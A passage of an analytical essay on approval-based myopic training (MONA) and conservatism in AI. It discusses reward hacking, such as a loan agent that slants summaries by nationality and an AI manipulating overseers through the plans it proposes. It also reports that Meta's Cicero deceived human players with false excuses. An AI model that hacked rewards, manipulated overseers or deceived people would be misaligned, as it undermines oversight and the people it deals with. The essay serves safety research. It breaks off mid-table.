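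The designer also has to decide how long each step should be. For a research task that takes a day, Lindner suggested letting the agent work for perhaps an hour and then judging whether its approach is good. The ideal step is the longest one in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set one up irreversibly. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good strategies. They also save labour, since an eight-hour task needs 480 judgments with one-minute steps but only eight with one-hour steps. A more capable agent could do more harm in an hour, so the longest safe step may get shorter as the agent's work becomes more valuable.

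### Six ways to decide what to approve

Even with the horizon fixed at one step, the loss of competitiveness can range from severe to none, depending on how the overseer determines approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, including the three mentioned earlier. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Plans the AI can learn | How a long hack could return |
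|---|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | Plans the overseer could carry out | The first step would help the overseer too |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the AI carries on | Plans the overseer can understand | The overseer misjudges where the step leads |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | Plans the forecasters can foresee | The forecasters see that a hack will pay |
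| Finishes the task themselves, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | Plans that work in the overseer's hands | The AI steers the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Plans that work in the simulator | The hack works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task for real and uses the result | Anything ordinary training can find | Nothing prevents it |

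In the ambulance example, the first method gives the moving crews 40 seconds' worth of approval, while the second could give them 100. The coding and loan experiments used the second method.

They also tested the fourth method on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide the loan, and used the result as approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions followed nationality. Training was still myopic, but the hack came back because approval now depended on an outcome.

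A small amount of feedback may be safe enough to be worth having. For an agent that operates a computer, Farquhar and colleagues suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. They expected the overseer to make occasional mistakes. If the task were to book a table, the overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking link, and then approve going back. The agent would still book the table, though somewhat inefficiently.

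### A learned overseer

People can't judge every step of a long training run, so a developer would probably train a model to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera puzzle.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

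The first two rows come from results Google DeepMind had already released, and only the third comes from Heath's own training runs. Replacing ideal approval with a learned overseer seems at first to lower capability by 88 percentage points.

Most of that gap is probably due to undertraining. Heath's learned-overseer runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best run used 1,536, which would cover only about 30 full-length attempts at the puzzle if each step is one move, and an agent with that little practice will usually fail under any overseer.

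Undertraining also weakens the safety result. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking or both. Most configurations had only one run, so even the 11.9% could change considerably with another random seed.

The overseer in this experiment was also trained to predict the hack, an advantage that a real one might lack. It consisted of two simple classifiers, one for the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and one for the probability that it would lead to the hack. Its approval was the first probability minus the second. Training the second classifier requires somebody to recognise the hack, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

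### Does a useful overseer bring the danger back?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training of this kind has a high cost and no clear benefit.

The disadvantage of training on human approval is that the overseer has to predict what the agent could otherwise find out by trying. Suppose an agent sends an email to a possible customer. In ordinary training, the overseer can give no reward at first and a high one if the customer replies with an order. In approval-based training, the overseer has to decide whether the email is good before the customer replies. For a long project, the overseer would need to understand in advance every method the agent is supposed to learn.

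Ngo's doubt about the benefit follows from this. An overseer who can train a competitive agent must be good at imagining where its actions lead, and so is still judging by outcomes, though imagined ones. Filan put a version of Ngo's example to Lindner. In it, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda for AI. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest, and approves, either because the imagined propaganda is persuasive or because the overseer expects the book to sell. The AI then learns to plan manipulative books.

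Ngo argued that an overseer who couldn't imagine the book in enough detail to be swayed by it also couldn't imagine a good book, or a working rocket, in enough detail to reward the right early steps. Training that relied on this limit to prevent manipulation would therefore also fail to make the AI competent.

Lindner agreed that the manipulative policy could get the highest approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The example starts with an AI that already plans to manipulate its overseer. Training changes a model gradually, and the first clumsy moves towards a hack usually look odd to people, so they get less approval than ordinary good work.

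Filan replied with a case in which small changes are enough to lead to a hack. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling good and approving, and so approves now. A slightly stronger version then gets slightly more approval. Lindner did not object to the logic, but said the question was how often a step that looks good locally also sets up a hack.

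Others have defended approval-based training by arguing that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, whereas with approval, a series of separate judgments would have to go wrong to produce one. Ngo objected that the judgments aren't separate, since they all rest on the same forecast of what will happen.

Farquhar and colleagues consider Ngo's concern reasonable and offer no guarantee against it. They add that an agent might reason about its own situation and use a single step to commit its future selves to some plan. MONA's rewards don't encourage this, but an agent could learn to do it in some other way.

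Ngo's argument about competitiveness seems strongest for work whose success is easy to recognise afterwards but hard to predict, such as sales emails and many business decisions. It is weaker where overseers can find a proposal's flaws by reading it, and barely applies where each training episode already ends after one step. Lindner noted that ordinary training on human feedback is already more or less MONA, because it usually rewards one response at a time. Using MONA for a chatbot may therefore barely reduce its competitiveness, and the dispute is mostly about agents that work for hours or days.

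### The half-informed overseer

Ngo argues as if an overseer either has foresight or lacks it. Filan pointed out that overseers can foresee some things and miss others, and that the worst case is when they foresee a good result but not the bad means of reaching it.

Suppose an AI proposes an unusual company structure that will make money through fraud. An overseer who can't tell where the structure leads has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees the fraud will reject it. But an overseer who correctly predicts large profits and misses the fraud will approve this first step of the hack. A little more forecasting skill can therefore make an overseer's approvals worse.

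Lindner accepted this description but thought the two safe cases were more common, since it would be strange to be very good at predicting an outcome and yet unable to see anything wrong with how it comes about. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market.

Filan then suggested a more ordinary route, in which the AI hands the job to something else that pursues a target, such as a computer program, a company or another person. The overseer may know from experience that a capable contractor will probably hit the target, without knowing how. Forbidding the AI to delegate would be difficult, since even asking a friend for help is delegation. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves because the contractor will probably succeed has built the expected outcome reward into the approval. Lindner said designers have to avoid this, but admitted to having no general way of doing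 so.

This exchange makes the trade-off in the table of six methods more specific. A developer who finds approval-based training too uncompetitive will want better forecasts, and the easiest to get are those that predict only a plan's results. Forecasts that also explain how the plan leads to those results are safer but harder to produce.

### What a realistic test would measure

MONA's developers chose tasks in which ordinary training would hack the reward in a way that people could easily see, which favours MONA in any comparison of true performance. On a task with an accurate reward, ordinary training should do at least as well as MONA. The developers did not intend the experiments to estimate how much less competitive the method would make a commercial system.

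The team had begun with more complicated coding tasks and settings with several agents. Lindner told Filan that the language models of the time rarely tried sensible strategies there, so both myopic and ordinary reinforcement learning had little good behavior to reinforce. He expected realistic tests to be much easier by 2025. However, Farquhar and colleagues said the core team had moved on to other work and they hoped others would take up the question.

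A realistic test would also have to count the resources needed to collect approval. MONA saves some computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through long sequences, but Lindner thought that producing the approval would probably take more resources than this saves. But approval can also speed up learning, because an agent that finds out early which first steps are good spends more of its training exploring from promising positions.

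Filan proposed measuring the loss in capability directly by training a Go program with a strong amateur's position estimates as its approval, then seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur. Hacks couldn't confuse the result in Go, so the gap between this program and one trained in the ordinary way would be the capability lost by relying on the amateur's judgment. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it, but preferred to start by trying several kinds of approval on a practical task for which people already want the best possible agent.

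## Why might the most valuable plans lie near human practice?

Until someone runs an experiment like the Go test that Filan proposed, estimates of how much conservatism reduces competitiveness will depend mostly on how close people expect the best plans to be to human practice. There are several reasons to expect a small reduction. Some support keeping an AI close to what people would do, while others support only the looser rule of limiting it to what people would endorse.

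### Recognising a good plan

When Lindner advises students, he sometimes sees a research proposal that he thinks is great but would never have come up with himself. He told Filan that an agent learning from his approval could therefore become much better at research than he is, and better still if stronger researchers judged its proposals.

This argument assumes that people can recognise good plans they couldn't produce, and can do so accurately enough to train an AI. Lindner's experience supports the first assumption better than the second. He knows that he liked the proposals, but a proposal can impress an adviser and still produce nothing useful.

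An overseer gains little from a more inventive AI if they can't tell which of its plans are good. Let r be the correlation between the overseer's ratings of plans and how well those plans would turn out. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the top 1% of plans by rating gains r times 2.67σ, where σ is the standard deviation of how well plans turn out. That is 2.4σ when r is 0.9 but only 0.8σ when r is 0.3. Even if an overseer with an r of 0.3 kept only the top one in a million, the gain would be about 1.5σ, less than a perfect judge gets from keeping the top tenth.

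Overseers may also be worst at judging the strangest plans. Filan imagined a business agent with an odd plan that a simulator predicts will do very well. If the overseer doesn't trust the prediction, the agent learns to do something less profitable. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason why judging students may be easier than judging an AI. People evaluating a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good work, not just to please them. They may have much less evidence of this for an AI, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

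Lindner's argument defends approval and does nothing for imitation, since an AI that imitated him would rarely come up with the proposals he admires.

Researchers could test the argument by having experts rate proposals in advance, then carrying out a random sample that includes some the experts rejected. If the ratings predicted success as well for unusual proposals as for ordinary ones, overseers could approve plans far beyond their own ability. If many of the rejected proposals succeeded, requiring approval would rule out many good plans. Funders' existing records can't settle this, because funders usually carry out only the proposals they approve and so don't learn how many of the others would have succeeded.

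### More of the same work

Much of what people want from AI requires no new plans. A city short of dispatchers would gain a lot from software that handled every call as a good dispatcher does, at any hour and for a few cents a call.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025) provides figures that support this view, although it is about economic growth, not conservatism. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the paper attributes about a fifth of this (0.4 percentage points) to research and development (R&D). Roughly half came from giving workers more capital, such as machinery, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to create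 most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

They also expected AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it could take over research completely, because research involves much more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, including just one of the five most important.

If most of the value comes from ordinary work, an AI that stays close to what people would do could capture most of it. But R&D is a poor measure of how much unfamiliar plans are worth. Most laboratory work follows standard methods, while an AI could run an ordinary warehouse in a way no manager would think of. The figures also count a better machine as capital when a firm buys it, though somebody had to invent it first. And they reflect only the ideas people found, so they don't measure the value of ideas beyond human reach.

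A forum reply, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, argues that research depends far more on the best ideas than on avoiding mistakes, so exceptional ability matters more there than in most jobs. Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, has since fit this expectation well. The reply adds that R&D in AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons could affect national power much more than its share of growth suggests. So a country might lose a lot by restricting its AI to familiar plans, even if nearly all its economy could run on them.

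A company with many similar offices could test how much familiar plans are worth by giving every office the same AI, requiring half to keep their existing procedures and letting the other half redesign the work. If the first group achieved most of the second group's gain, the restriction would reduce competitiveness only a little in that kind of business.

### What practice has already tested

Human methods have also been tested over time. Hospitals and firms tend to drop what fails, so a method that has lasted for decades has probably survived problems nobody wrote down. Other people also arrange their work around it. A lawyer may reuse a clumsy clause because courts have already ruled on what it means, while nobody knows how they would read a clearer one.

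In the ambulance example, crews use a station to restock drugs, clean the vehicle, go to the toilet and hand over to the next shift, as well as to wait for calls. A model that includes only travel times leaves out these other uses, which makes the station look wasteful. Crews who wait at supermarkets would need somewhere else to do all this, as well as the supermarkets' permission. At best, the moving crews save 100 seconds per call, while a new station saves 70. If the moving-crew scheme has more than a 30% chance of collapsing and saving nothing, the station saves more time on average.

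This is a reason to stay close to what people do, and also to distrust their approval. A planner who endorses the new scheme may know no more than the AI about all the purposes a station serves.

However, a method's survival shows only that it was good enough for the people who used it. Selection works badly when results are hard to see, which helps explain why physicians kept bleeding patients for about two thousand years. Some methods also exist because of human limitations that an AI doesn't share.

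David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make a similar point about human reasoning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They suggest that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton argue, an AI becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

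If the argument from long practice is right, strange plans will fail more often than familiar ones that were forecast to do equally well, and for reasons missing from the forecasts. The argument would be much weaker if a few small trials were enough to eliminate this difference, because an AI could then learn what an institution needs without copying its habits.

### What buyers would miss

Some of the abilities a cautious developer would give up have hardly any market. In a well-known disaster scenario, an AI kills everyone because it plans to fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No customer needs planning on that scale. Carlsmith expects buyers to want AI systems that pursue results over several years, but sees no clear commercial incentive for systems that optimise the indefinite future.

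Ordinary accounting supports this. A company that discounts future profits at 10% a year values a dollar due in five years at 62 cents, and one due in a century at less than a hundredth of a cent. If a project brings in steady profits forever, about 99% of its present value comes from the first 50 years, so a ban on planning further ahead would cost the company about 1% of that value.

But less than 1% of the value comes from the first month. MONA may limit an agent's optimisation horizon to an hour, which gives up far more than ignoring the distant future would. Human approval then has to stand in for nearly all the later profits, so the loss of competitiveness again depends on how well people can judge a plan in advance.

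Buyers also value predictability, and may prefer a system that does fewer things more reliably. In an early example, people preferred InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. This preference supports limiting an AI to what people would endorse, at least when customers see the work itself. But an investor in a trading fund sees mainly the returns and may not care how strange the trades were. Carlsmith grants that an AI that refuses to break the law will find it harder to make money whenever it could have broken the law without getting caught.

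Demand for longer planning horizons also has no obvious limit. An agent that can work alone for a week is worth more than one that needs approval every day, and one that can work alone for a month is worth even more. Developers could keep extending the horizon for good commercial reasons until it was long enough to be dangerous. An agent can do enormous harm with a three-month plan, even if it has no goal as vast as filling the universe.

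Prices could show which effect is stronger. If customers pay little extra for agents that go more than a few days without approval, developers lose little by requiring approval every few days. If the premium keeps rising for agents that run unsupervised for months or years, the restriction prevents something customers value.

### Enough for safety research

Lindner told Filan that MONA might produce systems well beyond human level, good enough to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. He doesn't claim that it can match the best that ordinary reinforcement learning might achieve with a well-specified reward. But if MONA can automate alignment research, the restriction would be only a small disadvantage in the work where help is needed first, even if it became a large one later.

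Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. These systems could help people design safer AI, forecast risks and restrain dangerous development. Carlsmith doubts the sweet spot would last long and isn't certain it will exist at all.

Much of the benefit could come from speed and numbers. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 researcher-years of work in one year, even if none had an idea that the best human researchers couldn't have. Carlsmith aims for research at or above the level of top human experts. An AI that imitated those experts could in principle reach the lower end of that range, so this argument applies even under the stricter rule of staying close to what people would do. Lindner hopes for better-than-human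 research, which imitation is unlikely to provide.

It is hard to know whether the research is any good. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging experimental work, since people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual research, where the main way to check an argument is for people to think about it. Human researchers already disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. That plan could fail if the conceptual problems turn out to be urgent.

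Checking could also take too many people. If it took a tenth as long as the research itself, checking 10,000 researcher-years of work would keep 1,000 people busy for a year. Carlsmith suggests that people could let the AI continue and intervene only when they notice a problem. This would save a lot of labour, but it would drop the requirement that people approve each step in advance.

One useful test would be to plant errors in AI-written safety research and see how many the experts find. If they caught the errors in experiments but missed those in conceptual arguments, a restricted AI could safely do only part of the research. Another test would be to check whether safety methods developed by a restricted AI still work on the next, more capable generation.

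### The ceiling on human judgment

Silver and Sutton use "prejudgement" to mean humans rating an AI's action before seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes training AI on "grounded rewards", which measure the effects of the AI's actions. A health assistant could earn reward when its user's resting heart rate improves, and a language tutor when its student does well in an exam. Human opinions can also count if they come after the person has experienced the result, such as a rating from someone who has eaten a cake rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

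MONA excludes this kind of feedback on earlier steps by design, so the objection applies to approval-based training as well as to imitation. Lindner accepts that there is a ceiling, so the disagreement is about how high it is, which Silver and Sutton don't estimate. Their examples of AI surpassing human knowledge come largely from games and formal mathematics, where the rules or a proof checker provide a reliable reward.

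They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents pursued long-term goals on their own, and that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human ways of thinking. As a safeguard, they suggest letting users' feedback change which measurements the AI is rewarded for, so that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. That is reasonable for cake recipes, since a bad cake does little damage, but the correction might come too late for plans that could cause irreversible harm.

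An overseer can also learn from experience while still approving plans in advance. A planner who doubts the moving-ambulance scheme could approve a one-week trial in one district before deciding on the full scheme. This is compatible with MONA as long as the trial's outcome doesn't change the reward for proposing it. The ceiling should therefore matter most for plans that look bad beforehand and can't be tried on a small scale. Silver and Sutton would be right about the ceiling if such plans often turned out to be very valuable, but it would be much higher than they suggest if a small trial were usually enough to persuade informed overseers.

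### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, goes further in *AGI Ruin*, an essay that MIRI published in 2022. He argues that people will be unable to check any AI plan powerful enough to save them. He has in mind a "pivotal act", a single action that drastically reduces the danger from AI. People can't perform such an act today, so an AI that could must know something they don't. But people who lack that knowledge can't work out everything the plan would do. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could safely use only after checking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

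Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw its design wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they didn't know.

He is no more hopeful about imitation. He argues that words show only the surface of human thought, so training on them alone probably can't produce a powerful system unless the system contains some intelligence that works out how people think. He says such a system is no longer really imitating people.

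The air conditioner is a good example of a valuable plan that an overseer couldn't approve from the drawings. But a sceptical king could have had one built and felt the cold air, at little risk. The argument is stronger for a plan that would affect the whole world at once and can't be tried first.

Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard when he asks for a full understanding of a plan's effects. Doctors prescribe drugs without understanding all of the drugs' effects. He could answer that drugs aren't trying to deceive anyone. He points out that people couldn't guarantee a plan was safe even if it came from a hostile human only as clever as they are.

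Carlsmith doubts that safety depends on any single act. Many people and AI systems could each make modest improvements that add up to a large one. People may be able to check a software patch or a new deception test, even if they could never check a plan to save the world.

In his reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith adds that people should find it easier to supervise AI systems of intermediate ability and to limit what they could do if they went wrong. He relies less on people understanding every plan than on the AI following instructions and refusing to seize power. He argues that an AI could do this reliably without thinking as people do, just as an image classifier can correctly recognise cats while processing pictures in an alien way. Recognising ordinary cats is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, because the search for that image could expose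 every flaw in what the classifier has learned about cats.

The same distinction matters for human approval, because an overseer who only has to reject unacceptable plans doesn't need to judge as accurately as one whose ratings the AI is trying to maximise. Approval-based training teaches the AI to maximise the ratings, so Carlsmith's optimism doesn't fully apply to it.

Carlsmith agrees that depending on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives would be extremely dangerous. His sharpest disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how much useful work earlier systems can do. Yudkowsky's claim would look much weaker if a large improvement in safety came from many pieces of AI work that people had checked one at a time, and stronger if experts repeatedly couldn't predict the results of the most useful proposals, even after a full explanation.

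## How far from human play are the best plans in games?

Games make the cost of staying close to human play unusually easy to measure. The rules define an exact reward, and researchers know how people play from centuries of game records. They can also have programs play each other hundreds of times, with and without human guidance.

### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. In an explanation reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver says the move shocked people because Go players learn from childhood to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. About 100 moves later,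 according to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 9.2 nats, the same as for the ambulance plan. A quantilizer that picked each move from the top 1% would play Move 37 at most once in every 100 such positions. A KL budget of 10 nats for the whole game would allow the move, but the program would have to play almost exactly like a person on all its other moves.

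AlphaGo could play move 37 because it used human habits only as a hint about where to look. One network, first trained on expert games, suggested likely moves, and another estimated who would win. The search gave each likely move a bonus that shrank every time it examined that move, whereas a KL penalty wouldn't fade in this way. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been very high to overcome the low probability the first network gave it.

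People can also play moves this unusual. Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 figure for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. An AI kept close to how strong players typically play would therefore also miss some of the best human moves.

### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

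They then trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it against its predecessors on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
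| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, with no search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also had different neural networks. In a separate test, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Those changes could account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

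AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, since it used much the same method as Zero but also learned from human games. Zero beat it 89–11 and was rated about 330 points higher. Master's use of human data may explain that whole gap, but Zero's larger network and long training may account for some of it. Master was still far better than any person, so learning from human games at the start didn't keep it near human level.

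Continuing to play like people weakens a program much more. Silver and colleagues trained another network, with the same design as Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them better than Zero's network did, but even with a search to help it, it was losing to Zero within the first 24 hours of Zero's training.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals had refined over centuries, then came to play new variations of some of them more often. Human players had already found a lot of good Go, which the program also learned before it found stronger play.

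In StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, human data was much more useful. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and its developers then trained it further with a KL penalty that discouraged it from drifting far from the imitator. Versions trained without human data were far weaker. A StarCraft player has to gather resources and construct buildings for several minutes before any of this helps them win, and a program that starts with random actions hardly ever gets that far. Human games can therefore improve a program by giving it a starting point, even if the best strategies turn out to be different from human ones.

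### Would experts have approved Move 37?

These comparisons are about what people would play, but approval-based training depends on what they would endorse, and accounts of Move 37 differ on that. Farquhar and colleagues say that no human overseer could have predicted how good the move was. Silver recalls that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues at DeepMind's London office, remembers an hour or two of uncertainty about what AlphaGo was planning.

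Filan, who follows computer Go, came away from the recording with a different impression. Lee had left the table when AlphaGo played the move. When he came back, he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a mistake. The commentators called the move unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Modern Go programs also rate it as the right move, which Filan says isn't true of all AlphaGo's strange moves. He thought a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly, though a good amateur wouldn't have. Lindner suggested that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it too.

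But for approval-based training to teach a program Move 37, experts would have to rate it above the ordinary moves available. It isn't enough that they don't think it's a blunder, and Filan conceded that people remained sceptical and didn't see why it was best. Lee also had good reason to take the move seriously, because AlphaGo had beaten him in the first game. An overseer at the start of training would have less reason to, because a weak program's odd moves are nearly all mistakes.

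Poker is a clearer case of experts rejecting a good idea. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat leading professionals partly by overbetting, which means betting far more than is already in the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, said that with $100 in the pot a person might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if feeling adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Top players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players who go all-in for no good reason. An overseer with the same experience would probably have rated these bets poorly. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

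Filan thought some Go openings were harder to approve than Move 37. The first move looks bad because there seems to be an obvious reply. The program answers that reply with something unexpected, and after two or three such surprises the player realises that the reply wasn't so good. Filan estimated that looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200, was often enough to see why the first move works. An overseer could therefore approve many of these openings after watching the program play a few continuations. A designer could also lengthen the optimisation horizon to ten moves, at some risk of reward hacking.

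Explanations might help too, but AI systems are not yet good at explaining such moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models why a chess engine preferred one move to another. They turned each explanation into a rule and tested whether the rule could tell good positions from bad ones among positions the model hadn't seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when simply asked, and 29.6% when it could choose from a library of chess ideas that it had built and tested beforehand. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations. When two of them judged the same pair, they chose the same explanation only 63% of the time, so even experts would often disagree about whether an AI had justified its move.

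### The amateur's Go program

The Go experiment that Filan proposed to Lindner would replace these impressions with a number. Filan had in mind a 5-dan amateur, a good club player but much weaker than a professional. An existing program of that strength could supply the judgments, so no person would have to rate millions of positions. If the program trained on those judgments became much stronger than the amateur, people could safely supervise plans well beyond their own ability. If it soon stopped improving, human judgment would set a low limit on how good the plans could be.

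The result would probably depend on how far the program is allowed to look ahead. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search, so looking ahead added over 2,000 points even for a network with excellent judgment. Filan suggested a version in which the amateur sees some continuations before judging.

Early chess engines were a rough version of the experiment with a very long look-ahead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that these engines relied on human knowledge and still became superhuman. Their programmers wrote down what makes a position good, and the engines searched through millions of positions for ones that scored well. So mediocre judgment can support superhuman play if a program can apply it to positions many moves ahead. This is encouraging about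 human judgment but less encouraging for approval-based training, which deliberately limits look-ahead.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tests a stricter restriction in chess and Go, using programs that search for good moves with a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitates human players. The programs predicted human moves better than the imitation model alone did, and won more than 85% of their games against it, a lead of about 300 Elo points. For comparison, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, says that no human Go player has been rated above 3,900, nearly 1,300 points below AlphaGo Zero.

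### When the other players are people

In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, a program can do better by staying close to human play. Seven players move armies and fleets, and they need allies to do well. In no-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat, players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from the moves.

A Go program can train well against copies of itself because the game has only two players and one's loss is the other's gain. If a person plays differently from those copies, the difference is usually a mistake that helps the program. In a game that rewards cooperation, the difference can hurt both players. Suppose two players each choose left or right and score a point if they match. People choose left 90% of the time. A program trained with its own copies might settle on right and score every time with them. With people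 it would score only 10% of the time, while a program that started from human habits would choose left and score 90% of the time.

piKL, a Diplomacy method from 2021, penalizes search for departing from human play. One version predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and raised the win rate against the best existing programs by a factor of 1.4. Another version beat search without the penalty and predicted human moves much better, so the restriction improved play here.

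Meta built on this method for its 2022 program Diplodocus. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that piKL models every player as wanting a high score while staying close to human play. The penalty for departing from human play therefore restrains the program's own moves and makes its predictions of the other six players more realistic. Only the first effect is conservatism, so if most of the benefit comes from better predictions, a program could predict humanlike play from others while choosing its own moves freely. Removing the penalty only from the program's own moves would test this, though some of the benefit could come from making moves that potential allies understand.

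The penalty didn't make Diplodocus's plans very familiar either. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues about several that surprised him. Playing Germany, which usually relies on armies, Diplodocus built fleets, attacked Scandinavia and left its border with France weak. Most players controlling France could have invaded but didn't, because they didn't see the fleets as a threat. Playing England in another game, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, so it couldn't build new units, but it later recovered to a very strong position.

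Zijlstra has since copied some of these ideas but still won't play the full German opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. As an overseer, he might have rejected the plan even if he had predicted its average result correctly, because he values consistency, which wasn't part of the program's reward. His preference might be the better one for an ambulance service.

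Cicero, Meta's program for the version with negotiation, shows that familiar behaviour can also be dishonest. Its developers made its messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. When an honest message would have hurt its position, it sent nothing. If it still needed the ally it had let down, it often apologised later for not having seen their message in time, and players usually believed this the first time. Zijlstra presumes it picked up the excuse from human players, who often say the same thing after a silence.

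### People learn from the programs

What counts as familiar changes once people have seen a machine's plans. Studies reviewed in *Computers and chess masters* found that the quality of Go players' moves was fairly stable until 2017, when a free program like AlphaGo came out. Move quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. South Korean players in the army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the program caused the improvement.

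Beheim analysed 118,348 games of Go between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and found that the arrival of superhuman programs disturbed the opening moves only modestly and briefly. The rate of change jumped in 2018 and soon fell back to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. One might have expected a larger change, since Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said after losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts.

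Human play may have been moving towards that of Go programs before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of Go games in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise after 2017. This supports the argument that long practice weeds out bad methods. But players who match a program's first few moves don't necessarily match its strength, since small differences add up over a 200-move game.

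Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn ideas from the internal workings of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They looked there for patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on several of these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

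| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
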